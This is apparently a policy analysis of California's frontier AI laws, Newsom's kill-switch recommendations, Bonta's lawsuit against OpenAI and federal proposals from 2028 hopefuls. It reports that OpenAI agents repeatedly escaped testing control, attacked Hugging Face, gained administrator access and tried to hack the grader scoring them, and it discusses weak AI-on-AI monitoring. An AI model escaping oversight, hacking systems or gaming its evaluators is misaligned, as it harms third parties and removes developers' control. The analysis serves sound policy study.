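Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by September 2026, but California had one. Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It is his only measure on frontier models that binds the companies building them. The two bills he signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), set rules for the people who check AI systems but do not require developers to hire them. His executive order of 18 September gave instructions only to state agencies.

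### The duties in SB 53

The law covers few companies. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

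A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk, addresses the risks it finds, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

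The company writes the framework itself, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its published promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this design as an answer to a dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies, which hold most of the expertise, choose their own precautions, but makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. Verification is the weak point, because California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, according to the report.

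The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much the law can miss. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The attack did no harm of that kind.

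The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could argue that OpenAI's agents fit this description, but OpenAI could reply that it was testing their hacking ability at the time. Newsom evidently saw the problem, because his September order asked for a new definition that would cover "recently reported incidents".

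Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, so it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

### Auditors without compulsory audits

SB 53 lets companies judge their own safety. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must disclose how much outside evaluators contributed to its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to use any. The two September 2026 bills are meant to create a supply of such evaluators.

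SB 813 puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of a scheme for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety risks. The agency must ensure that these organisations have the right expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

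AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), had auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for audits under state law. But California had no law requiring independent audits of AI systems, and the September bills did not create one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, noted that several bills had proposed such a requirement but none had become law.

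The version of SB 813 before that committee would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a tougher one for systems that go well beyond it. A company would not have been liable merely for failing to meet a standard, but technology trade associations still opposed the bill.

It is reasonable to build the auditing profession first, because a state can't sensibly demand audits before it has qualified auditors and a standard for them to apply. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the bills were a first step towards a system in which more audits would be compulsory. Until then, though, a company that expects a bad result can decline to be assessed.

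Some in the industry were already asking for more than this. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quoted, Amodei argued for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a power to block their release, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft. OpenAI called the California bills a step in the right direction but said it would prefer that the federal government require such assessments.

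### The kill switch in the order of 18 September

Contrary to what Colvin reported, no California law calls for a kill switch, though Newsom's order does speed up work on independent oversight. The text of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency three deadlines:

- By 16 November 2026, it must recommend possible changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting national experts and the Office of Emergency Services.
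- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the application rules and criteria for independent verification organisations.
- By 1 December 2027, it must finish preparing the scheme for AI auditors and start to run it.

Newsom's order mentions a kill switch for frontier models only under the first deadline, as one of four possible requirements. He asked the agency to study their "technical feasibility and potential efficacy." The order gives the new dates for the two auditing schemes but not the old ones, so it does not show how much time he saved.

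Newsom's publicity may have encouraged the mistake. In the headline of *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), published five days later, the Governor of California promised progress on "creation of a 'kill switch'", but used the word "potential" only in the text below.

That release named four advisers. Jason Goldman had been the first White House chief digital officer, and Alondra Nelson had run the White House science office under President Biden. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, had advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute.

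### The recommendations of November

The agency wrote its report with advice from the four, and Newsom released it on Wednesday 18 November. Its recommendations go further than his questions. The table draws on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and on Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of an article by the news site CalMatters.

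| What Newsom asked about in September | What the report recommended in November |
|---|---|
| Verification organisations working inside the labs of large developers | Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Independent checks on companies' safety frameworks and risk reports | Baseline standards that the state sets, with compulsory outside oversight |
| A kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside tests of whether it works | Proof from developers that they can shut a model down, and a state power to order a shutdown |
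| A wider definition of the incidents that companies must report | Wider reporting, with 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days |

The third row combines a kill switch, which the developer decides when to use, with a shutdown order, which the state could issue if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Headlines called both a kill switch, but only the shutdown order would take the decision away from the company. The federal government had already used a similar power against Anthropic in June, without a clear legal standard. A California statute could supply one, but its usefulness would depend on how legislators defined an emergency.

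Neither power helps if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A working switch would therefore have gone unused throughout the attack. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. Compulsory testing during development (the first row of the table) is therefore more likely to prevent a repeat than the switch (the third row), because an outside tester might find a weak test environment before a model escapes from it.

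The report also addresses the problem that an auditor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report recommends that the state license auditors, with the power to revoke their licenses, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies choose their auditors.

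The most ambitious recommendation, which goes beyond anything in the September order, would let the state cap recursive self-improvement that runs without human input. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials something to measure. The cap is narrower than a pause, since a company could keep improving its models by other means. But it would be hard to enforce, because AI already helps human researchers with much of their work and officials would have to decide when that help becomes self-improvement.

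All of this was still advice in early December. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature in January on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom can therefore campaign on the toughest proposals of his governorship without having to get them through the legislature, defend them in court or answer for how they work.

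Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report on the company's behalf. He had served on the expert panel whose work led to SB 53.

### What OpenAI has to do

OpenAI is a useful test of these measures, since it caused the July attack and has its headquarters in San Francisco. Its revenue is far above $500 million. Assuming that it has trained at least one model above the computing threshold, it had these duties under SB 53 in early December 2026:

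1. Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If OpenAI changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
2. Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model it releases, summarising the risk assessments, their results and any part that outside evaluators played.
3. Send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company, every three months unless it has notified the office of another reasonable schedule.
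4. Report critical safety incidents by the deadlines.
5. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

OpenAI does not have to allow an audit, build a shutdown mechanism or ask California's permission before it trains or releases a model. The state's criteria for verification organisations will be available from May 2027, and OpenAI may then hire such an organisation if it wishes. If the legislature enacts the November recommendations, outside testing and proof of a shutdown mechanism would become mandatory.

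The transparency report is due only when a model is released, so none was yet due for the unreleased model in the July attack. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as release. Before release, the state learns about a model mainly from the confidential summaries, and the public may learn nothing. The law exempts those summaries and the incident reports from California's public records act. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year, starting in January 2027.

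When the state did act against OpenAI, it relied largely on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his complaint cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still be useful in court, because the unfair competition statute lets the state build a case on violations of other laws. But Bonta did not need an AI-specific law to sue, and he could ask for more than SB 53 offers. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

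The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape, and that a swarm of its agents also gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems. It says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

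No court has tested these allegations yet. But if Bonta is right about the subpoenas, the state could not get a full list of incidents from the company even through a formal investigation, which is a strong argument for clearer reporting duties. Bonta deserves the credit for the lawsuit rather than Newsom, because Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

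On 29 September 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch for some AI models. SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have needed a written safety plan and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The attorney general could have sued developers whose failures led to severe harm.

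Jackson (2025) recalled in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had all publicly criticised the California AI bill, and that opponents said some of its requirements were technically impossible. Musk supported the bill, and two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom criticising the company's opposition.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on firmer evidence and asked a group of experts to help develop them.

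*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended independent evaluation of advanced models and said lawmakers should consider protecting whistleblowers, but it did not mention a kill switch. Wiener praised the report and told CalMatters that it might influence a scaled-down version of his measure, SB 53. When Newsom signed that bill that September, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

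His first objection is hard to reconcile with what he did next, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The objection applies to any law that covers only the largest models, whether it requires shutdown mechanisms or published paperwork. His appeal to evidence is a better defence. In 2024 nobody had seen a swarm of agents attack another company, and a law written in advance might have required the wrong precautions. Amodei later defended his own change of mind in much the same way.

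But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, OpenAI would have been preparing for its first compulsory audit in 2026, or might already have had one, when its models escaped. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in the test environment. Critics can fairly point out that Newsom rejected compulsory audits and shutdown mechanisms in 2024 and asked his officials to study both in 2026. His supporters can answer that he changed his view after the facts changed.

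### Pennsylvania, Illinois and Maryland

In his speech of 17 September, Shapiro cited an order he had already signed and made a request to Washington. The order, presumably the one he signed in September 2023, limits how Pennsylvania's government uses generative AI. It can stop a state office from using a chatbot carelessly, but it puts no duty on the company that built it, and it would have made no difference to the attack on Hugging Face.

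In the parts of his speech that dealt with such dangers, Shapiro asked for federal rules that would require independent outside oversight and more transparency and would "prioritize safety above all else". Colvin also quoted him as saying that the job would take "national and, in fact, international, leadership". He was right, but this position also let him take up the issue without proposing new duties for AI companies in his own state.

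A state's purchases can give it some influence over the AI industry, because a supplier may accept conditions to win a contract. Newsom tried this too in March 2026, when he ordered his administration to make sure that the AI it buys protects civil rights and privacy. Unlike a statute, however, such conditions bind only the companies that agree to them.

Under Pritzker, Illinois had a law that made outside audits compulsory, a requirement that was still only a proposal in California in November. McNerney's office could defensibly call SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation as a scheme to certify verification organisations, but Illinois had gone further in requiring companies to let outsiders check their work. Ziosi lists Illinois and New York as states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. New York's grew out of the bill that Alex Bores championed.

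When Pritzker responded to Coxon's resignation in September by demanding action from the industry and Washington, he was asking them to follow a step he had already taken. A weakness of his law is that the quality of its compulsory audits depends on the auditor. California's scheme for certifying verification organisations could help if Illinois accepted the same organisations. Pritzker and Shapiro also reversed their positions on data centres, which is a separate issue from model safety.

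Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, another Democrat often mentioned for 2028, had done less about frontier models. In January 2024 he signed an order on the responsible use of AI in state government, and that spring he signed a law requiring state agencies to list and assess their high-risk AI systems. Like Shapiro's order, these measures govern the state's own use of AI.

### How far a state can reach

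Geography helps California more than the others. According to Newsom's order, the state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, so its officials can inspect offices and question staff that Pennsylvania's officials would struggle to reach. California's rules also affect other states. A company that assesses a model to comply with SB 53 will usually release the same model across the country, and people in every state can read the transparency report.

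But no state can bind a developer that does no business there, and the US Constitution limits how much a state can burden trade with other states. Governors also can't negotiate a treaty with China or set export controls. Newsom said on his podcast that "California will do what it can." Bores also thought federal action was necessary, but he was glad to see governors starting to work on their own rules, which he called a "vibe shift".

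The greater threat to state laws is preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides them. In June 2025 Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's main spending bill, GovTech reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. In the order he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked for a proposal that Congress could enact.

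An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53, and California was still working out how to apply the state law. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still make states more cautious, especially those with less money than California to spend on lawyers.

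SB 53 already allows for a federal system of incident reporting. If Washington adopts reporting rules at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow those instead, even if the federal rules don't require them to send a report to California. The clause covers only incident reporting.

When Newsom released the November recommendations, he asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or at least treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would let Illinois keep its compulsory audits even if Congress required less. A ceiling would give companies one set of rules nationwide, which is the main argument for preemption, but Illinois would lose its audits unless Congress required them everywhere.

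## What federal rules did the other potential candidates propose?

Congress already had dozens of AI bills before it on 14 September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The Democrats who spoke up that month added proposals for quite different problems. Khanna wanted a federal agency to decide whether a company may release a model. Ossoff wanted inspectors inside the companies, and Gallego wanted senators to investigate. Kelly proposed a fund that would pay to help workers but would not regulate the models. He turned his idea into a bill within a week of the AP report, while most of the other proposals were still only a few sentences in a speech or a post.

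### A regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation

Khanna made the most specific demands in reply to Coxon. In a post that Beeton reproduced, he asked for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aeroplanes, and criminal penalties for anyone who releases a model without certification. He also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers in the industry and hearings with researchers such as Coxon.

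Buttigieg used the same two comparisons on *Meet the Press*, but he held no office and could not introduce a bill. Murphy wrote that regulation could "easily" stop companies from racing each other blindly and let research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us". He did not describe how the regulation would work, and judging by the two industries Buttigieg cited, it would probably not be easy.

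The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each nuclear plant, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The table shows the main stages in simplified form, with the closest equivalent for AI.

| Stage | Nuclear plant | Passenger aircraft | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | The company submits a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit | The manufacturer and the FAA settle which safety rules the design must meet | Approval before a large training run |
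| Before use | The company submits a final analysis to get an operating licence | The manufacturer tests the design to get a type certificate, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate | Certification before release |
| In use | NRC inspectors work at the plant full time | Manufacturers and airlines report defects | Resident inspectors and incident reports |
| After a major change | The company applies to amend its licence | The manufacturer applies for a new approval | A fresh review after further training |
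| After a serious failure | The NRC can order a shutdown | The FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type | An order to withdraw the model |

Since 1989 a nuclear company has also been able to apply for a single licence that covers both construction and operation.

Inspection, incident reporting and withdrawal orders carry over to AI fairly well, because a version of each has already been tried. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, California collects incident reports, and the Commerce Department forced two models off the market in June. But while the FAA can ground a fleet of planes, no agency can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

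Certification is much harder to copy, because an agency that certifies models needs to know what counts as passing. In aviation, any failure that would bring down a large passenger aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers check this by measuring how often the parts fail and combining the results, rather than by flying a prototype for a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft loses a vital function only if two separate systems both fail in the same hour, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing both is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which meets the standard.

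That multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. AI agents often run on the same model, so whatever leads one to attack the wrong target may lead the others to do the same. Using a second copy to watch the first therefore adds much less safety than a second hydraulic system does. A hydraulic pump also performs much the same on a test bench as in flight, whereas the agents in July tried to hack the grader scoring them. The closest thing AI has to a failure rate is one expert's judgement, such as Hubinger's "above 10%".

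An agency could start certifying AI companies before it has a number as good as aviation's. It could refuse any company that has not tested for particular dangerous abilities, or whose test environment an outside team can break out of. A certificate would show only that the company had taken known precautions, but the weakness behind the July attack was one that known precautions address. The agency would have to describe the certificate honestly, or it would give the public the "false sense of security" that Newsom warned about in 2024.

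The timing of certification also matters, because Khanna's penalties were for releasing an uncertified model, and one of the two models in the July attack had not been released when it broke into Hugging Face. In the nuclear process, a company needs permission before it builds the plant. Khanna evidently saw the need to regulate earlier. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cited a CNBC report of 29 September that Khanna was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, again with criminal penalties. The ban would apply inside the laboratory, but it is closer to a pause than to a licence.

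Speed is another difficulty. The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a review that long would in effect stop them from releasing new ones. An AI agency would have to work in weeks, as Trump's voluntary framework does, so it would learn less about each model.

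Vance objected for a different reason. He suspected that the companies asking for regulation wanted to shut out smaller competitors, and said their requests felt like a "Trojan horse", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*. The worry is reasonable, because a $20 million license application would be a minor expense for Google but might bankrupt a start-up. Congress could largely avoid this by requiring licenses only from the biggest developers, just as California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on them.

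A regulator can also grow too close to the companies it licenses. Congress broke up the NRC's predecessor in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1996 it removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. But the FAA later let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The problem could be worse in AI, where the companies employ so many of the people who understand the newest models. The federal office with the most testing experience, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. That history strengthens Khanna's case for a separate agency.

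Two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had already proposed an alternative in June. Their bill would put the federal rules for frontier models into one law. Representative Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the terms it defines. They include independent verification organisations, the kind of body that California's SB 813 certifies, and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so the drafters at least tried to set a standard for passing. But the bill would also override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

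By early December Congress had not created a licensing agency for AI. Congress's two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so Khanna and anyone else with a bill will have to reintroduce it.

### Ossoff's inspectors, biodefence and treaty

According to Colvin, Ossoff told his September rally that "a capable president" would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", strengthen the country's defences against bioterrorism, press Congress for a law and seek an international treaty on AI. Ossoff blamed an "ancient establishment, barely capable of email" for the lack of action. Colvin gives no details of how any of the four proposals would work.

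Inspectors would have an advantage over certification at release because they could be on site while a company is still testing a model. An inspector with access to OpenAI's logs might have noticed the July attack before Hugging Face raised the alarm, although one person watching hundreds of agents could easily miss it.

But Ossoff probably has the legal steps in the wrong order. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Courts make exceptions for some closely regulated industries, and a nuclear company has to accept inspectors if it wants a licence. AI companies had no federal licence, so a president could send in inspectors only with the companies' consent or under some existing power that a court would accept. Otherwise, the legislation that Ossoff put third would have to come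 first.

In September 2026, the companies' consent might have been enough to put some of Ossoff's idea into practice, since Amodei had just invited outside evaluators into Anthropic. But the accord of 29 September provided for company auditors rather than government inspectors. Ossoff's idea is valuable mostly because inspectors who answer to the government can alert officials even when the company would rather they didn't.

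Good inspectors would also be expensive. They would need to recognise warning signs in a model's test results, and AI companies pay people with that skill far more than federal agencies usually can. METR and similar bodies could supply some inspectors if Congress paid for them.

Defence against bioterrorism addresses a separate danger, that a model could help somebody make or spread a deadly virus. Governments can reduce that danger without regulating the models. For example, they can stockpile protective equipment, watch for unusual outbreaks, or require companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences. These measures also work against a terrorist who uses a foreign or open model, which American inspectors could not prevent, but they don't work against agents that hack computers. Biodefence was the part of Ossoff's list with the best chance of adoption under Trump, whose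 task force commissioned advice on biosecurity the following month.

The treaty is the most ambitious proposal and the furthest from happening. It would depend on whether inspectors could verify that countries were complying. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors can measure a country's uranium and compare the result with its declarations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no such system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. An AI treaty would probably be harder to verify than the nuclear treaty but easier than the biological one. Inspectors could count chips and find large data centres, but they would struggle to tell from outside whether a data centre was running a chatbot or training a dangerous model.

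A president also needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so Ossoff's treaty would need votes from both parties. The closest step by December was a September agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel lets two governments warn each other but doesn't require them to limit what they build.

### Gallego's select committee

Gallego wanted a select committee, which is a panel the Senate creates for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Such a committee can hold hearings and, if the Senate gives it the power, demand documents and testimony, but it cannot regulate companies.

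His reason was that AI might be the first technology that could both destroy humanity and be controlled by something other than humans. That is a reason to act urgently, and a committee seems slow. The Senate had also already studied AI at length. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. He and three colleagues published a "roadmap" for legislation in May 2024, but no broad law on AI safety followed.

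The better argument for Gallego's idea is that no Senate committee is in charge of AI. A bill that Kelly introduced in June to improve the measurement of AI's effects on jobs went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026). The Finance Committee handles new taxes, and several others handle cyberattacks, weapons and consumer protection. A single committee could at least ask OpenAI about all of these issues.

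A Senate committee with subpoena power might also get evidence that California's attorney general says he could not get from OpenAI. It could question executives under oath and in public, which no voluntary framework allows.

The most encouraging precedent is the Church Committee, which investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It uncovered illegal surveillance and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and Congress passed a law on intelligence surveillance in 1978. That was three years after the investigation began, which is quick for Congress but much longer than the 6 to 12 months covered by Amodei's warning about swarms of agents.

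This proposal needed the least agreement of any, because the Senate can create such a committee without the House or the president. It still needed the support of the Republican leaders, who controlled what came to a vote for the rest of 2026.

### Kelly's fund for workers

Senator Mark Kelly first published a plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" in September 2025, and on 24 September 2026 he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act to create it. His *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes the fund as a dedicated federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities.

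Two days earlier, Kelly had complained on the Senate floor that Trump and Johnson were not taking the potential dangers of AI seriously, according to Blog for Arizona's *Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a Secure and Regulated AI System* (2026). The local press did not distinguish between the speech and the bill, and O'Sullivan (2026) wrote in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* that Kelly was calling for limits on the technology. But the fund would not limit what any model can do, so a company could pay every tax in the bill and still lose control of its agents.

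Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) gives the main terms. The largest technology companies would pay three new taxes:

- a tax on revenue from digital advertising
- a tax on the use of AI, based on the data that it generates
- a tax on AI companies' "excess profits"

The Treasury would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. A council of AI experts, including people from labour, higher education and workforce development, would oversee it. Some of the money would go to small businesses and to paid service jobs that lead to careers that rely on human judgement or physical presence. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks.

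For a worker who earned $1,000 a week, 75% is $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full 26 weeks. Unemployment benefits vary by state. If the worker's state already pays half of the former wage, the bill would add $250 a week, or $6,500 in all.

Workers apparently would not have to prove that AI had taken their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, who supports the bill, describing it as a stronger safety net for people who lose work "through no fault of their own", which is the usual test for unemployment benefits. A general test makes sense because employers rarely cut staff for a single reason, and officials would spend months arguing about whether AI or poor business was to blame.

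It also makes the scheme expensive. Roughly 2 million Americans were drawing unemployment benefits in an ordinary week of 2025. Paying each of them an extra $250 a week would cost $26 billion a year, so the first $30 billion would last about 14 months even if the fund paid for nothing else. This estimate is illustrative, and a cap on payments to high earners would lower the cost. But it doesn't include large job losses from AI, which would raise the cost.

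Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, praised the bill's "admirably detailed revenue proposals", but describing what a tax applies to doesn't show how much it would raise.

The tax on excess profits may raise little from the companies best known for AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Anthropic recently had two profitable quarters, but it may still owe no income tax after years of losses. The large profits are at Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell infrastructure for AI or distribute it in their products. According to the paper, these five companies received $75 billion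 in federal tax breaks in 2025.

In its early years the fund would therefore probably depend on the advertising tax. American digital advertising revenue was about $259 billion in 2024, so a 10% tax on all of it would roughly cover the $26 billion. Jason Goldman, who also advised Newsom on California's recommendations, supported Kelly's bill because the industry pays for it. But Google and Meta could pass some of the tax on to the businesses that buy the advertisements, many of them small.

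The tax on AI use has the advantage of not depending on profits. But the amount of data a system generates is a poor measure of how many jobs it replaces. A student who asks for a long story could generate more taxable output than a company that replaces its call centre with AI that gives short answers.

Free-market critics had doubted the plan since its first version in 2025. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* contrasted that version with the strong regulation of AI models that other Democrats had proposed, and found it had too little detail to judge what it would change. The 2025 plan also suggested charging companies for heavy use of power, water and land, according to *In the News*, Senator Mark Kelly's collection of press coverage. The three taxes in the 2026 bill do not include this charge, which would have fallen directly on data centres.

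Critics can also say that Kelly is solving a problem that has not arrived. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment in late October. Kelly seems aware of how little anyone knows, since two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young, had joined him in June on the bill to collect better data. His supporters answer that training schemes take years to build and that Congress usually acts too late. Ramzanali also argues for changing the tax system early, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI replaced many workers, the government would lose income just as more people needed help.

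A House bill deals better with the uncertainty about job losses. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, at a rate that rises with unemployment. Companies would therefore pay more if the feared job losses happened, but the rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

Sanders went much further than Kelly. According to Roll Call, the bill he introduced in June would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million. They would pay in shares, giving the government half of each company, and a public fund would use the proceeds for dividends to taxpayers and services such as health care. Both senators' plans would tie support for workers to the success of the companies that might replace them, but only Sanders's would give the public votes in how those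 companies are run.

Neither man's bill had a co-sponsor on 25 September. A month later Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a narrower bill on unemployment insurance, co-sponsored by Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. According to Blake, it would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) noted that this would double their length. Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, was therefore backing a rival to the benefits part of Kelly's bill.

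### Harris, Van Hollen, Booker and Slotkin

Colvin's report does not mention Kamala Harris, Van Hollen, Cory Booker or Elissa Slotkin, although all four came up in talk of 2028.

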